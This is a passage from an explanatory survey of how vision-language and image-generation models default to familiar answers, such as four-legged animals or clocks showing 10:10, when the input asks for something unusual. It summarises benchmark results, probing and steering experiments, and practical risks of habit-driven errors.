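| Optical illusions | Half of the pictures altered to reverse the usual answer | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern around it | 22.44% |

The overall average overstates how well the models counted. The illusion questions need only a yes or no, so guessing would score 50%, and half of those pictures are unaltered. The models averaged 11.4% on the other six domains. The patterned grids also test something different. The researchers invented the patterns, so any bias towards the wrong answer comes from the neighbouring cells, not pretraining.

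The models were right about 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals. When they were wrong, they gave the animal's usual number of legs 94% of the time. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be interpreted as a question about the species, but "Count the legs" is less ambiguous. Across all seven domains, phrasing questions the second way raised accuracy only from 16.45% to 17.65%.

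Accuracy on logos was 17.57% for shoes and 0.44% for cars. A car's badge takes up little of the picture, so difficulty detecting small details may explain part of the difference, although changing the image resolution had little effect.

### What triggers the familiar answer

The researchers cut photographed objects out of their surroundings and redrew flags and boards without their familiar setting. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the bias rate to 35.12%. They conclude that the background leads models to the familiar answer. But the bias rate fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, which suggests that roughly half of the answers that no longer matched the familiar value were still wrong.

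The researchers also printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. This lowered average accuracy by 4.49 points, to 12.56%. The name doesn't help with counting, so the drop suggests that knowledge associated with the word influences the answer. Accuracy fell most for o3 and o4-mini, by more than six points each.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible gained 1.87 points. Asking them to double-check gained 2.70.

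### Can the models see and count?

The researchers checked how far the information about the extra leg travels in LLaVA-OneVision, a very small open model. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using only the numbers inside the model. They did the same for drawings of four or five rectangles:

| Source of the answer | Legs | Rectangles |
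|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after projection | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could still detect most of the difference in the model's last layer. The model is therefore unlikely to have failed to register the extra leg, but the probe result doesn't show that it could have used the information, because the probe had learned this exact distinction from 5,598 pictures. The five-legged animals had also been edited an extra time, and the probe may have detected traces of that editing. The rectangles avoid that problem, but the model did poorly on them too, so it is weak at counting even when no familiar answer interferes.

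Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, designed a test in which counting should be easy. They first posted the paper in May 2026 and have since added newer models. The test has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, most with few parts to count. The altered pictures include a car with six wheels and a parrot with four legs. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

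Each question had four options, so random errors would land on the usual number about a third of the time. On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors did, and about 74% did when the models had to supply the number themselves. This is better evidence than the extra legs in VLMBias, where miscounting by one can also give the usual number, because many of the changes in CounterCount are larger.

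The human scores come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture. Those people had passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that pictures might be altered. The models had no such warning, but adding one raised their average score on altered pictures by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word ("animal" for "parrot") made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised the score by 4.3 points. The picture alone therefore seems enough to trigger the familiar answer, even if a printed name can add to the effect.

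Models also gave the usual number more often when parts had been removed (64 to 67% of pictures) than when parts had been added (22 to 36%). They were right about 82% of altered buildings but 20% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, probably because real cottages vary in their number of chimneys, while nearly every text about insects describes them as having six legs.

Poor counting still explains some of the errors. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more. It did not fall this way on ordinary pictures, where a model can answer from memory. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives stronger evidence of weak vision. Its 85 questions include counting tangled loops and enclosed regions, which have no familiar number. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

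Worked examples offer another way to separate the two explanations, because they are unlikely to give a model a visual skill it lacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put up to 32 pictures with correct answers in the prompt for tasks on counting, colour, shape, direction and position. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only explained the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

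The examples may also have biased the models toward answering as if pictures were altered. In the counting task, these two models became 6 to 7 points less accurate on ordinary animals. The gains were smaller and less selective in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

VLMBias includes a smaller experiment that gave models one normal and one five-legged animal as labelled examples. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animal pictures rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and o4-mini sometimes disputed the labels. When the researchers also stressed that the labels had been verified and told the models that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8%. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time but was right only 8.3% of the time, so most of its answers were wrong in some other way.

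The effect of model size is unclear. In VLMBias, the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models had a bias rate of 67.94%, compared with 52.56% for the smaller one, and the larger of two Pixtral models also had a higher rate. In CounterCount, larger models usually did better, except in the Gemma-3 family.

### Altered optical illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A model trained on text about the illusion can answer that they are equal without using the picture. VLMBias includes versions of this and five other illusions in which the usual answer is wrong, such as an Ebbinghaus figure whose two central circles differ in size.

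| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.68% | 65.91% |

In this paired test, a model that always gives the famous answer would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. Four of the five models came fairly close to that pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned the other way, but its average of 54.29% over both versions is also near chance.

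The scores alone don't prove that memory overrode the picture. A model that can't see a small difference between two circles would call them equal in both the original illusion and the altered one, and "equal" is also the well-known answer to the original. To rule that out, researchers would need to show the same two circles without the surrounding ones, so that the model would have no reason to recognise the illusion.

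### When the picture wins

The prior doesn't always beat the picture. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects, for example to make a strawberry blue, and combined pairs of objects so that a fly looked bigger than a strawberry. They then asked three models with about 7 billion parameters each two contrasting questions about every picture:

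- "What color is *this* strawberry?" The answer is in the picture.
- "What color are *most* strawberries?" The answer is red, whatever the picture shows.

When shown recoloured objects, the models answered the question about "this" object correctly 82 to 84% of the time. They answered the question about "most" objects correctly only 38 to 47% of the time, compared with 84 to 87% when the picture showed the normal colour. They often gave the colour in the picture when the question asked for general knowledge, so here the image overrode what the models had learned in pretraining, contrary to the user's instruction.

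These results differ sharply from those on leg counts. A likely reason is that counting legs is harder than recognising a colour. Colour fills the whole object, while counting legs requires finding each one and telling it from the others, so a picture with an altered leg count probably provides weaker evidence against the prior. But the models and pictures also differ between the studies, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

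Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows the answer a model favours at each layer, to compare the remembered colour of an object with its colour in the picture. When they showed LLaVA-Next a recoloured object and asked what colour "most" objects of that kind are, the remembered colour typically gained probability in the middle and later layers, and the colour in the picture often overtook it near the end. The lead changed at least once in 58% of these cases, compared with 25% and 11% in the other two models, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

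### Steering between picture and memory

The two questions also gave Golovanevsky and colleagues a way to control which source a model uses. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model a blue strawberry, ask about "this" strawberry, and record the activations (the numbers inside the network) at the last token of the prompt.
2. Show the same picture, ask about "most" strawberries, and record the activations at the same layer.
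3. Subtract the second set from the first, and average the differences over many pictures. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a shift towards the picture.
4. Add the vector to the activations at the last token while the model answers a question.

As a formula, for D pictures and a given layer:

vector towards the picture = (1 ÷ D) × sum of (activations for "this" − activations for "most")

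Both recordings use the same picture, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the picture's effect and leaves the effect of the question. For example, if the average activations had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.3) for "this" and (0.2, 0.5) for "most", the vector would be (0.6, −0.2). Reversing the signs gives a vector that points towards general knowledge.

The researchers added the vector at several neighbouring layers and report the range that worked best for each model. They applied it only to cases that the model had originally got wrong. These are the shares in which the answer changed as intended:

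| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

Steering towards the picture worked much better than steering back to general knowledge, and it shifted attention towards the image more than changing the question did. The 92.5% is a share of earlier errors, not the model's accuracy after steering.

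Like context-aware decoding, steering requires access to the model's internals and knowing which source the user wants. The study also didn't test counting. Alzahrani and colleagues tried a related change in CounterCount, strengthening 14 open models' attention to the parts they had to count. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model.

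### Longer reasoning, cropping and newer models

As with altered puzzles, longer reasoning helped only to a limited extent. On a subset of VLMBias questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so with the longest reasoning, models gave the familiar number less often but gave other wrong answers more often. The models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, which could explain the drop in accuracy. In 36.1% of cases, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

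When o4-mini could use tools to crop or enlarge the picture before answering, its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. It used the tools on 29.66% of questions, and its average accuracy on those was 51.59%. That figure probably overstates the tools' benefit, because the model chose when to use them. Even with tools, it answered only 8.33% of the questions about animals correctly.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, made that decision for the model by supplying crops and enlargements of the altered part. The better of the two aids raised accuracy on altered pictures by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 points for GPT-5, both of which started at about 47%. For six open models, the change ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. On counting questions, even the most helpful aid lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. The prompts included the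 usual fact before the question, so this test was harsher than most users would set.

Cropping can also make ordinary counting less accurate. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), it reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 32.2% to 25.2%. Letting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put plain marks on the objects raised its accuracy from 25.2% to 43.4%. Training may determine whether a crop is useful. In *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), two models' accuracy on two general visual tests changed by at most 1.1 points when they received the crop they had requested. A model trained with rewards for using crops gained 6.8 and 4.3 points.

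Newer models have improved unevenly. On VLMBias, GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals. The newest closed models with published results on altered pictures seem to be GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both in CounterCount. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of all 16 models on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. These scores were measured with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the models can do.

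Some much smaller models do far better on extra legs because their developers trained them to point at objects. Moondream-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, lists the location of each leg, and the researchers used the number of locations as its answer. It was right for 74.36% of the VLMBias animals. Molmo-72B does not always point, but when it did, it was right 90.11% of the time. Pointing was less useful for other subjects. On altered logos, Moondream-2B scored 16.91%, and Molmo-72B scored 9.46% even when it pointed.

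## Generating pictures that depart from the usual

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, can draw the usual arrangement when the text asks for another. If a user asks for a clock showing 2:35, the model will often draw one showing 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. Vision language models can make a similar mistake when interpreting pictures, miscounting the legs of an altered animal because they default to the usual number.

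### From a description to a picture

Many of these models use diffusion. In training, software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, over a few dozen steps. The early steps largely determine the layout, and the later ones mostly add detail. Other systems generate a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text.

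Training reduces the network's average error, so when the caption and the noisy picture don't show where a clock's hands should be, its best prediction leans towards the most common position. Captions of watch photographs probably seldom mention the time, so a model trained on them has many examples of hands at 10:10 but few that connect "2:35" with the angles of the hands.

### What stronger guidance does

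Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance to match the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it for models that draw a picture from a category label, such as a breed of dog. They randomly removed some labels during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. In a text-to-image model, the prompt takes the place of the label. At each step of generation, the model makes both predictions and combines them:

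adjusted prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction without it

This has the same form as context-aware decoding, with w setting the strength. Raising w moves the picture towards the prompt and away from what the model would draw without one. According to *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), the pictures then match the prompt better but vary less.

Like context-aware decoding, guidance can only strengthen a difference that the prompt already makes. If the predictions were exact, it would change the odds between two arrangements roughly as follows:

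adjusted odds = odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt ÷ odds without it)^w

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without a prompt the model draws 100 clocks at 10:10 for every clock at 2:35. The table shows the odds of 10:10 against 2:35 when the prompt asks for 2:35:

| Effect of the prompt | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 2:35 much likelier | 5 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 80 |
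| Leaves the odds unchanged | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Makes 10:10 likelier | 200 to 1 | 400 to 1 | 800 to 1 |

In the first row, guidance turns a failure into a success. In the second, the model has learned to draw a clock when asked for one but not where the hands go for "2:35", so no amount of guidance helps. The result in the third row could occur if the model associates any mention of a time with advertisements. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) also describes guidance as suppressing unlikely kinds of picture, and a clock at 2:35 may be one of them.

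### Clocks that return to 10:10

Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* (2026) gives two reasons why sellers set watches to 10:10. The hands look a little like a smile, which may make the watch more attractive, and they leave the logo and the date visible. Many watch pictures on the web therefore show this time, and image models presumably learned to draw it from them.

The most detailed test is by Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, who generated all the pictures on 7 October 2026. Each prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row, as wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time varied:

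- No time: the prompt did not mention one.
- Digits: the prompt listed the three times.
- Words: the prompt described each hand's position. For 2:35, the hour hand was seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand was at the 7.
- Words and drawing: the prompt included the same description and a plain diagram of the three dials with their hands in the right places.

Cazzaniga tried the prompt without a time on 52 models available through the platform Magnific, and 72% of the dials showed 10:10. The 20 current models, which included the latest generation from each provider, then received all four kinds of request. Each model generated one picture of each type of clock in each of three rounds:

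| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | not applicable | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Writing the time in the prompt reduced the share of dials at 10:10 from about three quarters to one quarter. Describing the hands in words did no better than writing the time in digits. Supplying the drawing helped much more. Two models could not accept a drawing, but on the other 18 it raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points over digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45).

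With digits, 57% of the dials were wrong, and 44% of those showed 10:10. Randomly placed hands would count as 10:10 only about 1% of the time, so these errors clearly follow the familiar pattern. But more than half of the wrong dials had other errors, such as swapped hands or a different wrong time.

Two AI models read every dial without knowing which time the prompt requested, and they agreed on 96%. A third model and then Cazzaniga settled the rest. A reading counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. With tolerances half as wide, the shares of fully correct pictures were 19% for digits, 17% for words and 69% with the drawing. No one has yet checked a random sample of the agreed readings by eye, so errors that both models made could remain.

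Twelve of the models were also available on another platform, Higgsfield, where they drew all three clocks correctly in 54% of pictures with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The same 12 models had scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific. The platform therefore hardly affects the results, but the choice of models does.

### Why the drawing helps some models more than others

The averages hide large differences. These are six of the current models on Magnific, with nine pictures for each kind of request:

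| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested | Correct with digits | Correct with words | Correct with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
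| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

A strong default does not always cause an override. Seedream 5 Pro usually draws dials at 10:10 when no time is specified, but it drew every requested time when the prompt gave digits. MAI Image 2.5 is the best candidate for override in the table. It put every dial at 10:10 even when the prompt gave another time, although the drawing showed that it could render the correct angles.

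Ideogram 4.5 has only a weak preference for 10:10, which can hardly explain why it never got all three clocks right from text. It drew most of the clocks correctly from the diagram, so its main difficulty seems to be turning a written time into two angles. Krea 2 failed with every kind of request, which could mean that it cannot draw the hands accurately or makes little use of the diagram. Each cell has nine pictures, so these findings only describe a small sample.

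An image model cannot answer a comprehension question in words, so it is hard to show that it understood the request. Cazzaniga's pilot study offers partial evidence. In six pictures, the model printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but still drew the hands at 10:10. The requested time clearly affected the picture, but copying "2:35" does not require working out where the hands go.

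The drawing may also have helped for a reason unrelated to angles. Some models copied its flat, simple style, and a simpler dial may be easier to draw or to read. Cazzaniga suggests several controls, such as attaching the same diagram without hands. Until someone runs them, the result supports using a reference drawing but does not show why it works.

### Giving the model angles instead of words

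Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested older models more strictly. A clock counted as correct only if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position, which is one minute for the minute hand and 12 minutes for the hour hand. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 each drew 960 clocks for requested times on the quarter-hour, and fewer than 1% were correct. The average error measured by the automatic readers was about 90 degrees per hand, which is what random positions would give.

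They also recorded which time each model drew most often while the requested time varied:

| Model | Pictures | Most common time | Share of readable clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1,000 | 10:10 | 33.7% |
| Flux.1 | 1,000 | 10:10 | 26.2% |
| Flux.2 | 1,000 | 10:10 | 48.0% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 100 | 10:10 | 47.0% |

More than half of each model's readable clocks showed a time other than the default. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, those times were almost always wrong too, judging by the accuracy scores. These two models therefore favor a default time and also generally fail to follow the requested one. The tests used each model's standard guidance settings, which did not solve the problem. Describing the hands' positions in words did not help Stable Diffusion 2.1, which still scored below 1%.

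The proposed remedy replaces the written time in the prompt with two special tokens, one for the hour hand and one for the minute hand. The user supplies the time as a number, and software converts it into an angle for each hand and then into the angle's sine and cosine. Using sine and cosine avoids the jump between 359 and 0 degrees, which are almost the same direction. A small network turns these values into the two tokens.

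Güzelant and colleagues trained this network, along with small additions to Stable Diffusion 2.1, on 10,406 clock pictures with known angles. For most training pictures, they restricted each token's influence to the part of the picture that contained its hand. They relaxed or removed this restriction for the others so that the finished model would work without it. Further training then discouraged the model from swapping the hands.

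Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which of three automatic readers judged the clocks, and human readers put it at 75%. Fine-tuning the same model on the clock pictures with the time written as text left accuracy below 1%. Training on more clocks at unusual times was therefore not enough, at least with this limited form of fine-tuning, and the way the prompt represented the time also mattered.

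The remedy needs accurately labelled training pictures and works only for quantities that angles can express. Accuracy varied considerably between training runs with different random starting points, mostly because some versions swapped the hands more often. The experiment used an old base model, so it does not show how much newer models would gain.

### Separating a default from an inability

Clock studies can compare a model's default with the requested time, but only for one kind of object. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 1,831 scenes that involve social stereotypes. Each scene has three prompts. For example, the neutral prompt might be "a mover helping with relocation", while the stereotype prompt specifies a man and the opposite prompt specifies a woman. The neutral prompt shows the model's default, and the other two test whether the model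 follows a request that matches or contradicts it.

The main experiment used Qwen-Image, an open model, to generate three pictures for each prompt. A vision language model judged whether each picture showed the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. The requested attribute appeared in 72.0% of pictures from stereotype prompts and 48.1% of those from opposite prompts. Every picture sampled for the woman mover prompt showed a man.

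They then grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype:

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Success, stereotype prompt | Success, opposite prompt | Opposite prompt, but the picture shows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

In scenes with no default, both prompts fail about equally often. The opposite prompt rarely produces the stereotype, and about 58% of its pictures show neither attribute. These failures occur because the model cannot draw the attribute clearly or the judge cannot recognise it, not because a familiar picture has replaced the requested one.

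When the default is strong, prompts that ask for its opposite fail in 46.5% of pictures, and two thirds of those failures show the stereotype. We would expect this pattern if the default were overriding the prompt.

As the default gets stronger, the gap in success between stereotype prompts and opposite prompts grows from about −1 to 44 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap grows as success on stereotype prompts rises, while success on opposite prompts does not fall. Some of that rise is automatic, since a model that always draws a man will satisfy a request for a man even if the word has no effect.

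Some attributes are hard to draw, so a fairer comparison leaves out pictures that show neither attribute, much as the adjusted score for altered puzzles leaves out attempts that missed the changed condition. Of the remaining pictures for opposite prompts, 93% show the requested attribute when there is no default, 81% when the default is moderate and 63% when it is strong. The default therefore still seems to matter after this adjustment.

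Dai and colleagues also identified four categories that pictures rarely reveal: socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality. Excluding these categories barely changed the strong-default group's scores, which were 97.3% on stereotype prompts and 54.2% on opposite ones. On another model, Stable Diffusion 3, both types of prompt succeeded about 27% of the time when there was no default. When there was a strong default, stereotype prompts succeeded in 96.4% of pictures and opposite prompts in 37.8%, while 47.6% of the pictures for opposite prompts showed the stereotype.

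The researchers chose the 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates because those scenes tended to produce stereotypes in Qwen-Image, so the overall rates do not describe everyday use. With GPT-5.4, a stricter judge that answered "neither" more often, the overall success rates were 54.1% and 40.5%. Grouping the scenes by default shows only a correlation, and nobody traced the stereotypes to their frequency in the training data. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 showed defaults about as strong as Qwen-Image's on neutral prompts, but the researchers did not test whether they follow requests for the opposite.

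### Wine glasses and unusual bodies

Some well-known failures have disappeared. OpenAI's DALL-E models failed to draw a wine glass filled to the brim. In *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a thread on the company's forum, users suggested that this was because people rarely fill one that far. A later post in the thread reports that OpenAI's next image model, GPT Image 1 from 2025, no longer had the problem.

Pictures of unusual bodies and objects improved over the same period. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT-4o up to three attempts at each of 17 requests and described any mistakes after each attempt. It failed 11 requests in November 2024 but only four in July 2025. The new successes in July included a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge.

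A request for an aeroplane with eagle's wings still failed, because the pictures kept the ordinary wings as well. A request for a bicycle without wheels also failed. The first picture kept the front wheel, which looks like a default to the usual design, but after three attempts the remaining fault was a badly drawn chain. A single failed request can therefore reflect both a default to a familiar arrangement and poor knowledge of how an object works.

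Davis's test is small and more than a year old, but in 2026 Wang and colleagues still had trouble generating clear pictures of altered animals for their own experiments. They consider this consistent with a bias toward familiar arrangements, although they also rejected pictures that were ambiguous or of poor quality.

### Does success carry over to other requests?

A model that draws a full wine glass may have learned to follow unusual descriptions in general, or its developers may have added pictures of full wine glasses to its training data. We cannot tell which from this well-known example alone. A useful test needs many unusual requests that are not already well known.

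The broadest one is CF-World, by Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* It has 1,092 scenarios from school subjects such as physics and biology. One prompt for each scenario follows the real world, another changes a law and describes the visible result, and a third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. These are the average scores for four of the 14 models, out of 1, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge:

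| Model | Real world | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The middle column is the closest to an explicit request for an unusual picture. GPT-Image-1.5 is from the family that reportedly solved the wine glass problem, yet it still scored lower on changed laws than on real ones. The open models' scores dropped much more. GPT-Image-1.5's score of 0.74 also suggests that it can draw unusual pictures well beyond a few famous examples.

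Familiarity explains only part of these losses. An altered picture scores zero if the ordinary version scored below 0.5, so models that draw ordinary pictures badly also get lower scores on altered ones. When Lei and colleagues replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptions, the scores of the ten open models rose by only 0.01 to 0.09. In a separate test with simple symbols and rules, such as gravity that points to the left, Qwen-Image scored 0.40 under both real and altered rules, so it seems to have been poor at following rules of any kind.

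Unusual combinations of objects were much easier to draw. On 113 pairs that seldom appear together, the open models scored between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on common pairs. Success on unusual pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can draw the result of an altered law.

Remedies may not carry over to new cases either. Güzelant and colleagues' clock model worked about as well on clock styles missing from its training, but they trained a separate model to apply the method to fractions of round objects, such as 40% of a pizza. Dai and colleagues tried to weaken a model's defaults on neutral prompts by rewriting the prompts or shifting the model's internal representation of them. The best versions raised a combined score for reducing bias and keeping the scene faithful by up to 9.5 points when the method was given the stereotype to counter. No version improved the score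 when the method had to use a stereotype recorded for a different prompt.

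## Following unusual but legitimate directions in practice

Anyone can see that a clock in a picture shows the wrong time. When a model returns to a default in text or code, the result often looks tidier than what the user asked for, so people miss it more easily. Five ordinary requests carry this risk:

| Request | What a model may do by habit | Harm if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Write advice as continuous prose, without lists | Use bullet points | Usually only annoyance, but a form that accepts plain paragraphs may garble the text |
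| Write code for a stated version of a library | Use the form that is most common in its training data | The code crashes on the user's system, or runs and gives a different result |
| Copy a passage with its errors | Correct the spelling | A quotation in a court filing no longer matches the original |
| Apply a contract in which "month" means 28 days | Count calendar months | A client misses a six-month deadline by about two weeks |
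| Ask before filling in missing details | Guess and carry on | A customer receives the wrong order |

The earlier experiments on transcription and redefined constants cover copying and local definitions in simplified form. Researchers have tested the other three requests more directly.

### Eight types of reversed habit

*Inverse IFEval*, the benchmark of requests that go against models' habits, has eight types of question. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated many more, and experts reviewed the results. Half of the 1,012 questions are in English and half in Chinese.

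A language model judged the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 88% of the time at first. The researchers then chose the best judge and prompt layout for each type of question, which raised the figure to 98%. These are the English scores, in percent:

| What the question requires | Range over 22 models | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
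|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object when a question is faulty | 5.9–65.9 | 34.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 11.1 |
| Include deliberate flaws, such as typing errors | 14.0–88.4 | 35.7 | 56.6 | 14.0 | 47.3 |
| Write code without comments | 61.8–86.2 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 75.6 |
| Avoid the usual format, such as lists | 16.0–72.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly | 0–93.9 | 21.9 | 58.4 | 14.3 | 57.4 |
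| Answer a simple question that resembles a standard problem | 38.1–70.6 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Follow only the last of several changing instructions | 39.5–84.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| Answer from a text that contains false statements | 45.7–85.2 | 51.9 | 68.5 | 45.7 | 72.2 |
| All questions | 30.4–75.7 | 40.3 | 54.2 | 30.4 | 49.2 |

The rows on code comments and formatting are uncertain. The overall scores add up only if the English set has 41 questions about comments and 99 about formatting, but the paper gives these counts the other way round. The paper probably swaps the labels on either the counts or the scores.

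In some failures, the model returns to its default behavior. ByteDance's own Doubao model, told to get only one of five easy questions right, answered all five correctly. Other failures have different causes. Claude Opus 4 was told to put one, two and three typing errors into successive sentences, but it miscounted and put four in the last. GPT-OSS-120B was told to avoid "bullet point format" but wrote a numbered list. The researchers counted this as a failure, though a user might have accepted it.

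The Thinking versions of Qwen3, which reason at length, scored 14 and 19 points higher overall than the Instruct versions, which don't, but they were much worse at objecting to faulty questions. The Chinese results show the same drop. One of Claude Opus 4's answers suggests how this can happen. Asked for the weight of an empty cup, it correctly worked out 75 grams and saw that this was not among the four options, but it still chose one of them, 45 grams, as one normally would on a multiple-choice question.

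### Does this come from pretraining?

The ByteDance researchers blame post-training for these habits, based on their own work preparing post-training data. ByteDance develops models, so this is a developer's first-hand account.

The scores alone do not show whether this is right, and the researchers did not count how often each format appears in pretraining or later training. The two Qwen3-235B versions presumably share their pretraining, so the 14-point gap must come from later training or from the reasoning itself. Their shared failures could come from either stage, so *Inverse IFEval* is weak evidence about pretraining frequency.

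It also does not measure how often ordinary users meet these failures. The researchers say the instructions need not be meaningful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. The comparison is fair, because skill at ordinary instructions did not always carry over to the reversed test. Among 15 models ranked on both tests, Qwen3-235B Instruct came fifth on the original IFEval, which uses conventional instructions, and last on the reversed one.

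### Code for a stated library version

A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programs can use. Its functions change between versions, and many projects stay on an old version for years because an upgrade could break them. Training text mixes code from all versions, so a request for a particular version can require code that differs from the most common form.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt named a library version, and the researchers ran the answers in that version. The versions were from 2014 to 2023, and most of the models had probably seen them in training. The best models of the time solved 48 to 51% of the problems. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to draw a plot with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library and used the setting "bw", although that version requires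 two newer settings.

This error looks like a habit, but the overall score doesn't measure how common such errors are, because ordinary programming mistakes lower it too. The researchers had no baseline for those mistakes, since they did not pose the same problems without a version number or test similar functions that had never changed.

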